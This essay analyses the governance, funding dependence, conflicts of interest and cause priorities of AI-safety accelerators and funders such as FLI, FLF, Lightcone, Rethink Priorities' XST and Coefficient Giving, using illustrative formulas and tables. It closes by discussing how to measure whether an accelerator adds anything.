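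Founders can also become associated with their parent organisation's public positions. FLI wants a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and Aguirre acknowledged that its 2023 open letter on the subject went more directly against AI companies' aims than its earlier campaigns had. CARMA might want information from those companies for its risk assessments, and their lawyers could hesitate to give it to a group led by someone on FLI's payroll. Neither CARMA nor FLI has reported such a refusal, but an accelerator can reduce the risk by stating in the founding agreement that the new organisation sets its own policy positions, and by letting the founder leave the parent's staff early.

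Lightcone provided 99% of FLI's income in 2025 through a grant of $45,197,838. All other donors together gave about $37,000. FLI's net assets at the end of the year would have covered about five weeks of spending at the 2025 rate. If a lawsuit, an investment loss or a disagreement among the directors stopped Lightcone's payments, FLI would have to cut its staff and grants quickly, and FLF would lose the organisation that handles part of its payroll.

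The collapse of FTX ended the Future Fund in much the same way. Spreading money across several charities would not have helped if every charity had relied on FTX. Lightcone is safer in one important respect, because it already holds the assets it plans to give away, but those assets can still lose value when markets fall.

### When the same person sits on both boards

Suppose an officer of an accelerator also sits on the board of a project that the accelerator funded, and the project asks for another $200,000. As an officer, she should compare the request with every other use of the money, but as a director of the project, she should try to secure its future. She may also have learned at a board meeting that two of the project's three researchers are about to resign. The accelerator would want to know this before paying, but she owes the project confidentiality.

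An accelerator employee who is also a director of a project can be biased when deciding whether to fund it, even if she gains no money from the decision. She may have recruited the founder, and closing the project would mean admitting a mistake. Competing applicants have no such representative when the decision is made. The conflict can also harm the project, because she has a reason to discourage it from criticising the accelerator's sister organisation or finding another sponsor.

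Board seats have benefits, which is why venture capital firms often take them. An accelerator officer on a project's board hears about trouble early and can help a first-time founder with budgets and hiring. The accelerator can keep some of these benefits by sending an observer who attends meetings without a vote, or by limiting the seat to the first year. An observer still hears confidential information, so the two organisations need to agree on what she may pass on.

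At the end of 2025 Aguirre, FLI's executive director, was on the boards of seven other non-profits, including FLF, Lightcone, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the wealth that advanced AI might create. His seat at Wise Ancestors more clearly puts him on both sides of a funding relationship. FLI gave Wise Ancestors $169,000 in 2024, by which time FLF had taken it over. If he joined its board before the grant, he should not have taken part in the decision.

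The accounts show only that the Windfall Trust has a shared director. FLI's itemised grants to American organisations in 2024 do not include the trust, and FLF's only detailed public return covers a year in which it spent nothing. A board seat is not evidence of a grant, so it does not justify counting the trust among FLF's projects. A conflict would arise if FLF considered funding the trust, and either organisation could clarify whether that ever happened in a short public statement.

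### Safeguards that work, and one that doesn't

Charities usually start with a written policy requiring directors to disclose their interests each year and to leave the room for decisions that involve them. Many also publish their grants and have independent directors set salaries, using comparable organisations as a guide. FLI reports doing most of this. In 2024 its whole board reviewed every director's disclosure, and a subcommittee of independent members decided on pay. FLI identified no conflicts of interest that year.

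The subcommittee had few people to draw on because FLI counted only two of its five directors as independent. These were presumably Tallinn and Krakovna, who received no pay and have no family tie to Tegmark. The subcommittee's decisions involved large sums. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and paid $333,185 to a director for consulting. The accounts don't name either recipient. These payments may be fair for the work done, and FLI disclosed them, but two people can provide only limited scrutiny of colleagues they have known for years.

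If FLF's board has not changed since 2022, all four of its directors also sit on FLI's board, so recusal doesn't work for decisions between the two. All four would have to withdraw from a vote on giving FLI money, leaving nobody to decide. On FLI's board, only Krakovna could vote on a decision involving FLF. Recusal works much better for decisions involving the Windfall Trust or Wise Ancestors, as long as Aguirre is the only person they share with FLF.

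A group like this needs outside oversight. FLF could add two or three directors with no role in FLI or Lightcone and require a majority of them to approve any transaction with a related organisation. It could ask an outside reviewer to assess new grants to projects that have FLF officers on their boards. It could also publish each of those grants with the name of the shared director, as the Windfall Trust example suggests. These measures would cost little for an organisation with $25 million.

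FLI's auditor concluded in June 2026 that the 2025 accounts were fair in all material respects, so the reported sums owed between related organisations are probably reliable. The auditor gave no opinion on how well FLI's internal controls worked, and it is not an auditor's job to decide whether FLF should have funded a different project.

### Donors with money in AI companies

FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The rule doesn't cover people who own shares in those companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in it. Both men are among the most important funders of AI safety work.

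FLI states that donors do not influence its positions, but it makes an explicit exception for Tallinn because he is a director as well as a donor. He therefore helps to govern an institute that campaigns on AI while having invested in Anthropic, one of the companies affected. With Tallinn on its board, FLI has publicly and repeatedly called for an AI pause that would probably reduce Anthropic's value, which is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that such investors buy silence.

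The pressure on a small grantee could be quite different from that on the director of an institute, who can argue for his view and be outvoted. The founder of a two-person project may avoid criticising a company in which her main funder has invested, even though nobody has asked her to and the funder might not have minded the criticism. A decision not to write a critical article leaves no record.

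Shared beliefs would look much the same as a conflict of interest from outside. People who think a safety-minded company should be at the frontier of AI are more likely both to invest in Anthropic and to fund groups that agree with them. If those groups rarely criticise the company, the cause could be the donor's shares, the donor's opinions or the groups' own judgement. A researcher could compare how groups with different funders responded to the same incident. It would help to know what each group had said before it received the money, since critics may not apply to a funder they expect to refuse them.

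Investments create a similar problem for endowments. In 2022 Lightcone held $11.6 million in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds, but its tax return doesn't list them. Its $129.5 million in public securities could easily include Microsoft, Alphabet or Nvidia, since most broad stock-market funds do. An endowment with such holdings may grow when AI companies prosper, which gives safety groups more money when the technology is advancing fastest. A crash in AI shares would shrink the endowment and could hurt the groups' other donors at the same time. A foundation can disclose its largest holdings and exclude AI developers, though excluding them may reduce its earnings.

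An accelerator's most practical protection is the ability to survive the loss of any one donor. Suppose it spends $1 million a year and has $500,000 in reserve. If a donor who provides 90% of its income leaves, the accelerator has less than seven months to find a replacement or cut costs. If the departing donor provided only 40%, it would have 15 months. With that much time, its founder can more easily publish something a funder will dislike.

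## Ranking AI work against other causes

Accelerators seldom publish a ranking of causes, but the projects they choose roughly show their priorities. XST, FLF and FLI all started with a broad interest in catastrophic risk and ended up working mostly on AI.

### How AI came first

Rethink Priorities created XST in early 2022 as its General Longtermism team. In the plan for April to October 2023, Snodin (2023) wrote that the team had no strong shared view of which longtermist priorities mattered most, so it preferred a mix of projects that would look worthwhile under several outlooks. It planned to spend 65% of its time on launching projects, 25% on research into broad strategic questions and 10% on whatever came up.

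The team changed the plan about a month after publishing it. Snodin explained in June that the members had been testing the plan since March and were learning quickly because the work was new to them. They were also responding to outside events, especially "the apparent increase in the tractability of some AI-related projects". He didn't say what had made those projects more feasible. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and FLI had published its open letter calling for a pause around the same time, so officials and companies were probably more willing to listen than a year earlier. Four of the top five projects on XST's list that year were about AI.

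This is a reasonable motive for moving into a field, but it can stop applying. Public attention makes a project easier but also attracts competitors, as XST found with its project to help AI companies coordinate.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned mainly to AI because of its urgency. Aguirre told Filan that AI was the danger "looming most quickly", and that if AI didn't cause the disaster, it would be because a pandemic or a nuclear war had come first. The current projects FLI listed in 2026 included an advertising campaign for AI regulation, a statement against unsafe superintelligence and a study by Aguirre on why superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them.

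FLF's formal mission is much broader. Its donation page, *Future of Life Foundation*, lists AI, nuclear technology, bioengineering, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and describes the list as incomplete. But CARMA studies AI risk, and the 2025 fellowship paid people to build AI tools. FLF has only a few known projects, so this focus on AI could partly be chance. The projects are still better evidence of FLF's priorities than the mission, which its directors can keep broad without giving anything up.

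### Wise Ancestors, the exception

One FLF project, Wise Ancestors, has almost nothing to do with AI. It began with Aguirre and a fellow professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, the geneticist David Haussler, who worked on the Human Genome Project. According to the university's *Genomics Institute faculty and staff help create non-profit to center Indigenous Knowledge*, they feared that a mass extinction would destroy genetic information that had taken millions of years to evolve. They wanted a non-profit that would help scientists sequence and store the DNA of as many species as possible.

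Haussler recruited Ann Pace to lead the project as she was retiring after 23 years at the university's Genomics Institute, where she had raised grant money and organised staff, according to the Press Banner, a local newspaper. FLI paid for a pilot with a grant of $106,000, according to its *2021 Grants*, and then recommended a grant of $1,113,685, according to its *Wise Ancestors* (2023). FLF took the project over, and Grantable, a directory for grant seekers, lists a further grant of about $800,000 from FLF in April 2025. The three grants total roughly $2 million if FLI paid the full amounts it recommended.

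As the founders worked on the plan, they decided that sequencing would do little good if people kept destroying habitats, so they changed it to require each project to also support conservation work led by Indigenous peoples or other local communities. The organisation asks those communities what should happen to the genetic data, including whether it should be public. Its community engagement director called this "a much slower and considered approach".

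The first three projects concerned the Bermuda cedar, a Colombian songbird called the Antioquia brushfinch, and an antpitta whose classification scientists are still studying. In December 2025 a Bermudian group, BioQuest, finished a draft of the cedar's genome, which is about four times as large as the human genome. Bernews' *BioQuest Drafts Bermuda Cedar Genome* (2025) names Wise Ancestors as one of three funders. An insect infestation in the 1940s killed about 90% of the native cedars, and people planted foreign junipers to replace them, so the next step was a genetic test to tell native cedars from hybrids. Wise Ancestors and BioQuest had raised 23% of the money for the test.

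The description of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Ann Pace on using Biobanking and Genomic Sequencing to Conserve Biodiversity* (2025) suggests that stored biological samples could help humanity recover from a global disaster. This is plausible for crops and the insects that pollinate them. The pilot did little to test the idea, because a cedar and two rare birds seem much less likely to help survivors.

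The case of Wise Ancestors also shows that a field can stop being neglected. In June 2026, the US government and a partner announced that they would sequence the genome of every species on the American endangered list, which has more than 2,300 entries, and preserve tissue from each (Ars Technica, *New effort will get genome sequences for entire Endangered Species list*, 2026). A small non-profit may still work better with local communities, but the case for it as a genetic archive is now weaker.

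Aguirre described the project to Filan as a slightly different angle on extinction that FLF had found interesting. The project came from his own concern about other species, and there is no sign that FLF first compared it with a pandemic or nuclear project. It is therefore weak evidence of how FLF would rank those causes.

### The value of the next dollar

Philanthropists often compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. They can combine these into a formula by assuming logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of spending on a problem solves the same additional share of it. If raising spending from $100 million to $200 million solves another 5%, the next 5% costs $200 million, and the 5% after that costs $400 million.

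Write *x* for current spending, *I* for importance, meaning the value of solving the whole problem, and *T* for tractability, meaning how much of the problem a given percentage increase in spending solves. The total value achieved is then

V = I × T × ln(x) + a constant

The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

dV/dx = (I × T) / x

So the value of the next dollar is importance times tractability, divided by current spending, *x*. Neglectedness enters through the division by *x*, so it can't raise the value of a cause with no importance, whereas in XST's weighted scores it can.

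In a hypothetical case, causes A and B are equally tractable. A is ten times as important as B and has five times the funding. Funders then become excited about A and raise its budget to twenty times B's.

| | Importance | Current spending | Value of the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause B | 1 | $100 million | 0.010 |
| Cause A, at five times B's budget | 10 | $500 million | 0.020 |
| Cause A, at twenty times B's budget | 10 | $2 billion | 0.005 |

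At first, a donor does twice as much good by giving to A as by giving to B. After the increase, giving to B does twice as much good as giving to A, although neither danger has changed. The two causes tie when A's budget is ten times B's, the same as the ratio of their importance.

The reversal applies only to the next dollar. If $2.1 billion were divided between these causes from scratch, the best split would still be about $1.91 billion for A and about $190 million for B. An accelerator that moved into B now would be correcting a small imbalance, and could still consider A the greater danger.

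Logarithmic returns are only a rough guide, and they are least accurate when spending is very low. The formula makes the first dollar in an empty field almost infinitely valuable, but $20,000 may achieve nothing if the smallest useful team costs $400,000. Total spending on a cause can also be high while an area within it, such as research on the concentration of power, gets little. And *x* should cover all the money that people will spend before the danger arrives, including money nobody has given yet, so it depends on when that happens.

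### Projects that arrive too late

To rank AI projects, an accelerator needs some view of when advanced AI will arrive, because a safeguard is of little or no use if it is ready only after the danger has struck or passed.

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI differ by more than twenty years. In July 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website that Aguirre helped to found, listed August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, put the median expert's date at 2050 for AI that would beat most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from these different definitions, but much of it is real disagreement.

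The following example treats those dates as three possible moments of danger. This is a simplification, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe before or well after it met any of these definitions. Three projects start at the end of 2026. The quick one takes a year, the medium one four years and the slow one ten. The slower projects do more good if they are ready in time. The benefits and probabilities are illustrative.

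| Project | Benefit if ready in time | Expected benefit if 2028 has a 50% chance, 2032 35% and 2050 15% | If the chances are 30%, 40% and 30% | If the chances are 10%, 30% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, ready by the end of 2027 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium, ready by the end of 2030 | 15 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Slow, ready by the end of 2036 | 30 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |

Each project ranks first under one set of probabilities. The quick project is best by a wide margin for someone who expects AI soon, and the slow one is best for someone who expects it around the middle of the century. In the middle column, the three projects are so close that the choice hardly matters. Aguirre told Filan he thought that whether general AI is expected in 2030 or 2035 changes what people in AI safety work on, whereas on most questions nobody cares whether a forecast is 70% or 80%.

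Building a new organisation is a fairly slow way to solve a problem, which is a drawback for incubators that expect advanced AI within a few years. An incubator may need a year to choose an idea and find a founder, who then needs another year or two to hire people and earn the trust of officials. That could easily use up most of the time before 2028, so such an incubator might do more good by helping an existing team grow.

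Large funders can hedge against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. At Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams spread their grants across earlier and later dates (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). An accelerator that launches one organisation a year can't do this, but it can at least record which date each project depends on.

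### Is AI safety still neglected?

In 2021, few people would have disputed that AI safety was neglected. Funding for it has since grown greatly. Coefficient Giving publishes its own funding totals for AI safety and for biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
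| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in roughly eight months |
| AI as a multiple of biosecurity | 5.6 | 5.4 | About 4.4, if biosecurity keeps its pace |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

This funder's spending on AI and biosecurity rose at least sixfold each, if biosecurity keeps its pace, so AI did not become more crowded relative to biosecurity. By the formula, the next dollar in either cause is worth about a sixth or less of what it was in 2024, and the ranking between them has barely changed. Causes whose budgets did not grow gained relative to both.

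At a ratio of 4.4, and assuming equal tractability, the next dollar does more good in AI than in biosecurity only if AI is more than 4.4 times as important. Someone who attributes 80% of existential risk to AI and 10% to pandemics should still prefer AI. If the figures were 60% and 20%, biosecurity would come first. XST assumes that AI accounts for a large majority of the risk, which could fit either pair of numbers.

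In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, pledged $1 billion within a year. Much of this money is for purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, divided the pledge among life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience". Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported the pledge mainly as a response to AI's effect on employment.

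Only the resilience programme overlaps much with catastrophic risk, and only in part. Its head, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million, or 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. The programme may grow, since the foundation plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and disease in the longer term. For now, adding the full $1 billion to the total for AI safety greatly overstates that total.

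Nuclear risk has no comparable new donor. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the OpenAI Foundation mentions a nuclear programme in these plans. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of work on nuclear policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Governments spend far more than philanthropists on nuclear security and public health, just as AI companies spend heavily on making their own models safe. That spending counts towards *x* when it pays for the same work. But governments are unlikely to pay outsiders to criticise their nuclear plans, so this criticism can still be underfunded when private budgets are small.

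Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only some of the money would go to AI safety, but an accelerator choosing a project now should still ask whether the cause will be short of money when the project is ready for a large grant.

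AI safety still lacks people, according to Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its impact. *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* advertised more than 20 posts at that foundation. If money is plentiful and founders are scarce, dividing importance by dollars gives the wrong answer, because it leaves out the value of an accelerator finding a capable founder, which a grant can't buy.

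That is the best argument for accelerators to stay in AI, but they now have a well-funded competitor. Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who will start ambitious AI safety organisations, especially staff at the leading AI companies. It approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Founders who could get that kind of help directly have less need of a small incubator, so the incubator has less counterfactual impact. An accelerator can respond by looking for founders Tailwind would miss, or by working in a cause where nobody offers similar support.

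### The case for other causes

The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely a pandemic or nuclear war is to happen first, which strengthens the case for funding other causes. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of a nuclear war severe enough to be a global catastrophe, and private funders spend $50 million a year trying to prevent one. Suppose also that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, that funders spend $1 billion on AI safety, and that both problems are equally tractable. The AI budget is close to Coefficient Giving's, and the other numbers are illustrative.

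The table gives the value of the next dollar spent on nuclear risk as a multiple of its value in AI safety. A figure above 1 means the dollar is worth more in nuclear work. The example counts nuclear risk only until advanced AI arrives, on the assumption that the world will then be too different for today's projects to matter.

| Advanced AI arrives | Chance of nuclear catastrophe first | Multiple if both catastrophes are equally bad | Multiple if the nuclear one is a tenth as bad |
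|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| October 2032 | 1.2% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 2050 | 4.5% | 9 | 0.9 |

If an AI disaster and a nuclear war would do equal lasting damage, nuclear work ranks higher in two of the three cases because the twentyfold difference in funding outweighs the larger risk from AI. If a nuclear war would do only a tenth as much lasting damage, AI work ranks higher in all three cases, but only narrowly if AI arrives in 2050.

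The disagreement over whether to put AI or nuclear war first is largely about recovery. Longtermists who put AI first usually argue that some people would survive a nuclear war and rebuild, whereas an AI system that had escaped human control might leave no survivors or never give power back. A defender of nuclear work can answer that nobody has seen a civilisation recover from such a war, and that the survivors might build a worse world. The second answer matters a good deal because if a war made later governments more secretive and hostile, they would probably handle advanced AI worse.

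Short timelines also reduce the value of work on other causes. A pandemic project that is ready at the end of 2027 gives about eight months of protection if advanced AI arrives in August 2028, but 22 years if it arrives in 2050. Unless the protection would still be useful once advanced AI exists, choosing nuclear or pandemic work is a bet that AI will take longer to arrive, though people sometimes present it as the safe choice for anyone unsure about AI.

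Biosecurity passes that test better than most other work. In its 2026 request for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. Zaremba prioritises defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. A better mask helps against a natural virus, one from a laboratory accident and one designed with AI, so a funder can support it without deciding which is most likely. A rigid division between AI and other causes would undervalue such defences.

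The second argument for other causes is that they have less money, and the formula captures most of this. But it leaves out how scarce money makes it harder for an accelerator's new organisations to fund their second and third years. A good AI safety project has several possible funders, while a good nuclear project may have one or two. Wise Ancestors had support from two related institutions and still had to appeal to the public for most of the money for its next cedar project. An accelerator that enters a poorly funded field should expect to fund its projects for longer, and therefore to start fewer of them.

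Uncertainty is a third reason to spread work across causes, though it justifies less spreading than people often think. Suppose AI is equally likely to be twice or eighteen times as important as another cause. On average it is ten times as important, and a donor who wants to do the most good on average should act as if ten were the known figure. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour the less important cause. Spreading the money makes sense because of diminishing returns, or because a cheap trial in a second cause could show that the first guess was wrong.

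Diminishing returns also affect the whole field much more than one small accelerator. If funders collectively spend too much on AI, an organisation with $1 million may do best to put everything into biosecurity. Splitting its money to match the ideal split for the field would achieve less and require its staff to learn several subjects at once, and XST's difficulties suggest that even one is hard. Rethink Priorities and FLF each had a handful of people on this work. A team of that size can specialise and leave diversification to the field, provided somebody checks that the specialists haven't all chosen the same cause.

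Moral uncertainty is different because people with different values may disagree about what counts as success. Someone who cares mainly about future generations will rank extinction far above any other disaster. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will give more weight to a war that kills a billion of them. Someone who values other species for their own sake would probably rate Wise Ancestors much higher than either of them would. A donor who is 70% convinced by the first view and 30% by the second could split the budget 70/30, or try to compare the stakes under both views. But that comparison requires a common scale, and philosophers don't agree on one.

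The first two people may disagree less than they expect. If advanced AI could arrive by 2032 and kill everyone, it threatens people alive today as well as their descendants, so the case for AI work depends much less on longtermism and much more on the forecasts. If advanced AI won't arrive until 2050 or later, their moral disagreement becomes important again.

At 2026 funding levels, it seems hard to justify every accelerator working on AI. The case for devoting the next project to AI is strong for people who expect advanced AI soon and believe it could end humanity's future. For people with moderate views on both questions, biosecurity is at least as good a choice, and nuclear risk is worth serious consideration for any team that knows the subject.

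### Tools for human reasoning

AI safety is also a broad category, so an accelerator that chooses it has to decide what kind of AI work to support. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) chose an unusual kind, AI for human reasoning. When it announced its 2025 fellowship, it claimed that this work "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

FLF argues that AI may change the world so quickly that leaders misunderstand what is happening, or understand it but fail to act together. It thinks either failure could lead to catastrophe, slowly or all at once. It hopes that better tools for judgement and coordination will ease races between developers and stop small, well-organised groups from exploiting everyone else.

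This work is attractive because one set of tools could help with many dangers. A tool that helps governments negotiate could be useful for an AI treaty, a pandemic or an arms dispute, so it would keep some value even if FLF turned out to be wrong about AI. By contrast, a method for making a specific model honest may become useless when companies change how they build models. FLF also argues that good judgement matters whether AI advances gradually or suddenly.

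Zaremba describes a similar change of mind at OpenAI. Its early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He now considers that only one part of the problem and thinks society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and cooperation between companies. This supports looking beyond technical work, but it doesn't specifically support reasoning tools, which aren't among the four areas his programme lists.

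The difference in funding also favours FLF. Ten fellows on the highest stipend would cost $500,000, while Resolution received $160 million in a single grant. If those were the total budgets for the two kinds of work, reasoning tools could be 320 times less important than alignment research and still rank equally. This comparison is too generous to FLF, because the formula is unreliable at such low spending and AI companies already sell products that help people research and plan. But the gap is wide enough that FLF doesn't need to show these tools are anywhere near as important as alignment.

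The most serious objection is that people often race because of their incentives, which better reasoning doesn't change. For example, suppose two AI companies can each slow down or race. The table gives the first company's payoffs, and the second company is in the same position.

| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Here both companies would prefer to slow down together, but each fears being the only one to do so. If the first company thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A tool that gave the company good reason to raise its estimate from 60% to 75% would change its decision and could prevent the race.

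If the only change is that a company racing alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. Both will race even if they understand that they would be better off slowing down together. Information about the other's intentions no longer helps. They need an enforceable agreement, and a tool would help only by making one easier to write or check. FLF's claim is therefore much stronger if fear and misunderstanding drive the race than if the prize for winning does.

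The tools might also help the wrong people. A company could use better forecasting to plan its race more effectively, and a small group trying to gain power could use the tools to coordinate as easily as the public could. Rich organisations usually adopt new software first. FLF could favour tools that rivals must use together, such as systems for checking compliance with an agreement, over tools that give one user an advantage.

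Reliance on AI could weaken the judgement it is supposed to support, a danger that Oly Sourbut, a researcher at FLF, discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. A person who always asks an AI system to check claims may lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong. If millions of people trusted one fact-checking tool, anybody who wanted to mislead them would have a good reason to corrupt it. A tool that shows its sources and reasoning reduces both problems, but only for users who read them.

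Metaculus offers some evidence about demand. Aguirre started it at the same time as FLI, partly to help FLI plan, but he told Filan that it had been useful to FLI "surprisingly little". The forecasts rarely changed a decision, though he believed some people left Ukraine before the 2022 invasion because Metaculus gave war a higher probability than most observers did. More often, he found the value in the work before a forecast, when people had to decide exactly what they wanted to know and which decision it would affect.

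FLI was a sympathetic user of Metaculus, which its leader had helped to build, but the site's answers seldom mattered there. Officials and company executives will be harder to persuade. Metaculus is a small sample, and newer AI tools can do much more than collect predictions. A fellow who wants to build such a tool should probably begin by finding a negotiator or regulator with a specific decision to make, and learning what would change that decision.

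## Measuring whether an accelerator adds anything

Accelerators usually report how many organisations they have launched. The number is easy to collect, but a donor can't tell from it whether the accelerator made any difference or whether the new organisations reduced any risk.

### What a count of launches leaves out

Accelerators don't agree on what a launch is. Aguirre told Filan that FLF had "sort of fully launched" CARMA, which is legally a project of its fiscal sponsor. Catalyze Impact describes the eleven organisations in its winter 2024/25 programme as participants, and only some of them had received initial funding. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (2024), Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team says it "sponsored or incubated" seven projects that year, a count that combines two very different kinds of help.

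Even with a shared definition, some founders would have gone ahead without an accelerator. Accelerators mostly rely on founders' own accounts of whether they would have. Sarah Pomeranz, who runs Consultants for Impact, said that nearly 90% of her organisation's impact over the past year depended on her working full-time on its core activities and on its ability to hire. She credited both to Rethink Priorities' fiscal sponsorship. Although she may well have needed a sponsor, the fair comparison is with the next-best one, which might have saved her almost as much time. Rethink Priorities also published her comment in an appeal for new projects, where it was unlikely to quote a lukewarm founder.

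Several organisations can each claim full credit for the same project. Suppose an accelerator finds a founder, a funder pays her salary and a sponsor employs her. If the project needed all three, each organisation can truthfully say that the project would have collapsed without its help. A donor who adds up their claims will count the project three times.

New projects also use money and people that would have gone elsewhere. If funding a new project with $400,000 means rejecting another that would have done 80% as much good, the gain is only a fifth of what the new project achieves. The size of this loss depends on what is scarce. Money was short in 2023, and Snodin thought this made new projects less valuable. EA Funds, a grantmaker in effective altruism, has since decided to close its Long-Term Future Fund and open a Transformative AI Fund. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive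 soon and thinks there are too few organisations to use it. If so, a new project will take less money from others, but it will still compete with them for researchers and managers.

The final benefit is the hardest to measure. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone from 10% to 9.99%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, which would be excellent value at almost any price. But nobody could observe the reduction in risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to compare about 140 million copies of the world with the project to as many without it.

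Evaluators therefore have to look at earlier steps. For a policy group, they can ask whether its advice reached an official, whether the official changed a decision, and whether the decision made anyone safer. The early steps are easier to check but are weaker evidence that anyone is safer.

### XST's year of incubation

Snodin's reflections of December 2023 are more useful than most accelerators' reports because he recorded how much staff time the work took as well as what it produced. Between 1 April and 1 December, Rethink Priorities spent about 2.5 staff-years (one staff-year is one person working full-time for a year) on incubation. Most of that came from XST's four members. From August, roughly one full-time person from Special Projects helped them find and support founders. The people involved had one to five years' experience working on existential risk.

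They produced one external project, a programme to prepare university students for careers in American AI policy, which Snodin expected to start in early January 2024. XST had spent another 0.4 staff-years on an AI advocacy project it had been running since June. Snodin believed this project had done some good but gave no measure of its effect.

The team first aimed to launch one project by the end of October, but in its later appeal for funds it gave the date as the end of November. It was behind on its other goals or had dropped them. Snodin considered the goals ambitious, so the delay only slightly or moderately lowered his opinion of the team's ability to carry out this kind of plan.

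He estimated that five full-time people with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only one launch. A team a quarter as productive would still have about a 22% chance of launching at least one project in 2.5 staff-years.

XST then stopped treating incubation as its default approach. Snodin's main reason was the difficulty of raising money. Funders set a higher bar than he had expected, took longer to decide, and were more sceptical of incubation itself. Some weren't sure whether the field needed more projects or better existing ones. Others doubted that a team with XST's background would be good at finding outstanding founders. XST also couldn't offer founders much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced candidates.

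The decision to concentrate on AI had made the job harder a couple of months into the work. Many AI projects have nothing to sell and take a long time to show results, so ordinary business experience is less useful. Their founders also need contacts in the field and a strong concern about the risks, because a badly run project could do real harm. This largely ruled out experienced entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, whom XST had hoped to recruit. Snodin still thought the focus on AI was right.

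He also came to think there were fewer strong founders than he had assumed, but he was especially unsure about this. XST had run only one full founder search, and few of the candidates knew much about American policy careers. A shortage of founders would explain this, but so would insecure pay or a recruiting team without the right contacts.

Snodin suggested several methods that XST hadn't tried, such as approaching conventional entrepreneurs, putting a lot of effort into persuading a few exceptional people, or designing projects around them. He advised many would-be incubators to found something else first, partly because he expected funding to improve within one or two years. He was roughly right, since Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025.

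Several promising founders had asked XST for help unprompted, but it could do little for them. XST might have achieved more by helping these people than by searching for founders, though people with good ideas and good contacts are the most likely to manage alone. One commenter on his post preferred having people with incubation experience help existing think tanks start new projects, because the think tanks already have staff, money and a reputation.

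### What became of the project and the team

Rethink Priorities chose the external project's two founders, Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, through a competitive hiring process. Joseph had founded a university non-profit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena was a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law and at a legal software start-up. They had never worked together. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, they were to spend four to six months from January 2024 designing and running a pilot. Rethink Priorities' advertisement for founders had suggested policy competitions, retreats and introductions to mentors.

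Renan Araujo, a former member of XST, gave the project $25,000 through Manifund for the pilot's venue and other costs. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 more to pay and support the founders for up to four months while it looked for other funders. Araujo disclosed that the idea came from his old team, that he would help govern the project, and that Rethink Priorities also sponsored his employer. He argued that the grant was worth making partly because others could learn from the pilot, since he knew of nobody else in the field who had recruited and paired founders through formal hiring. They could learn from it only if somebody published the results.

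What happened to the pilot next is unclear. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities named six of the projects it had supported that year, but not the pilot. The list was incomplete, so the pilot may have closed, changed its name, or continued without a mention.

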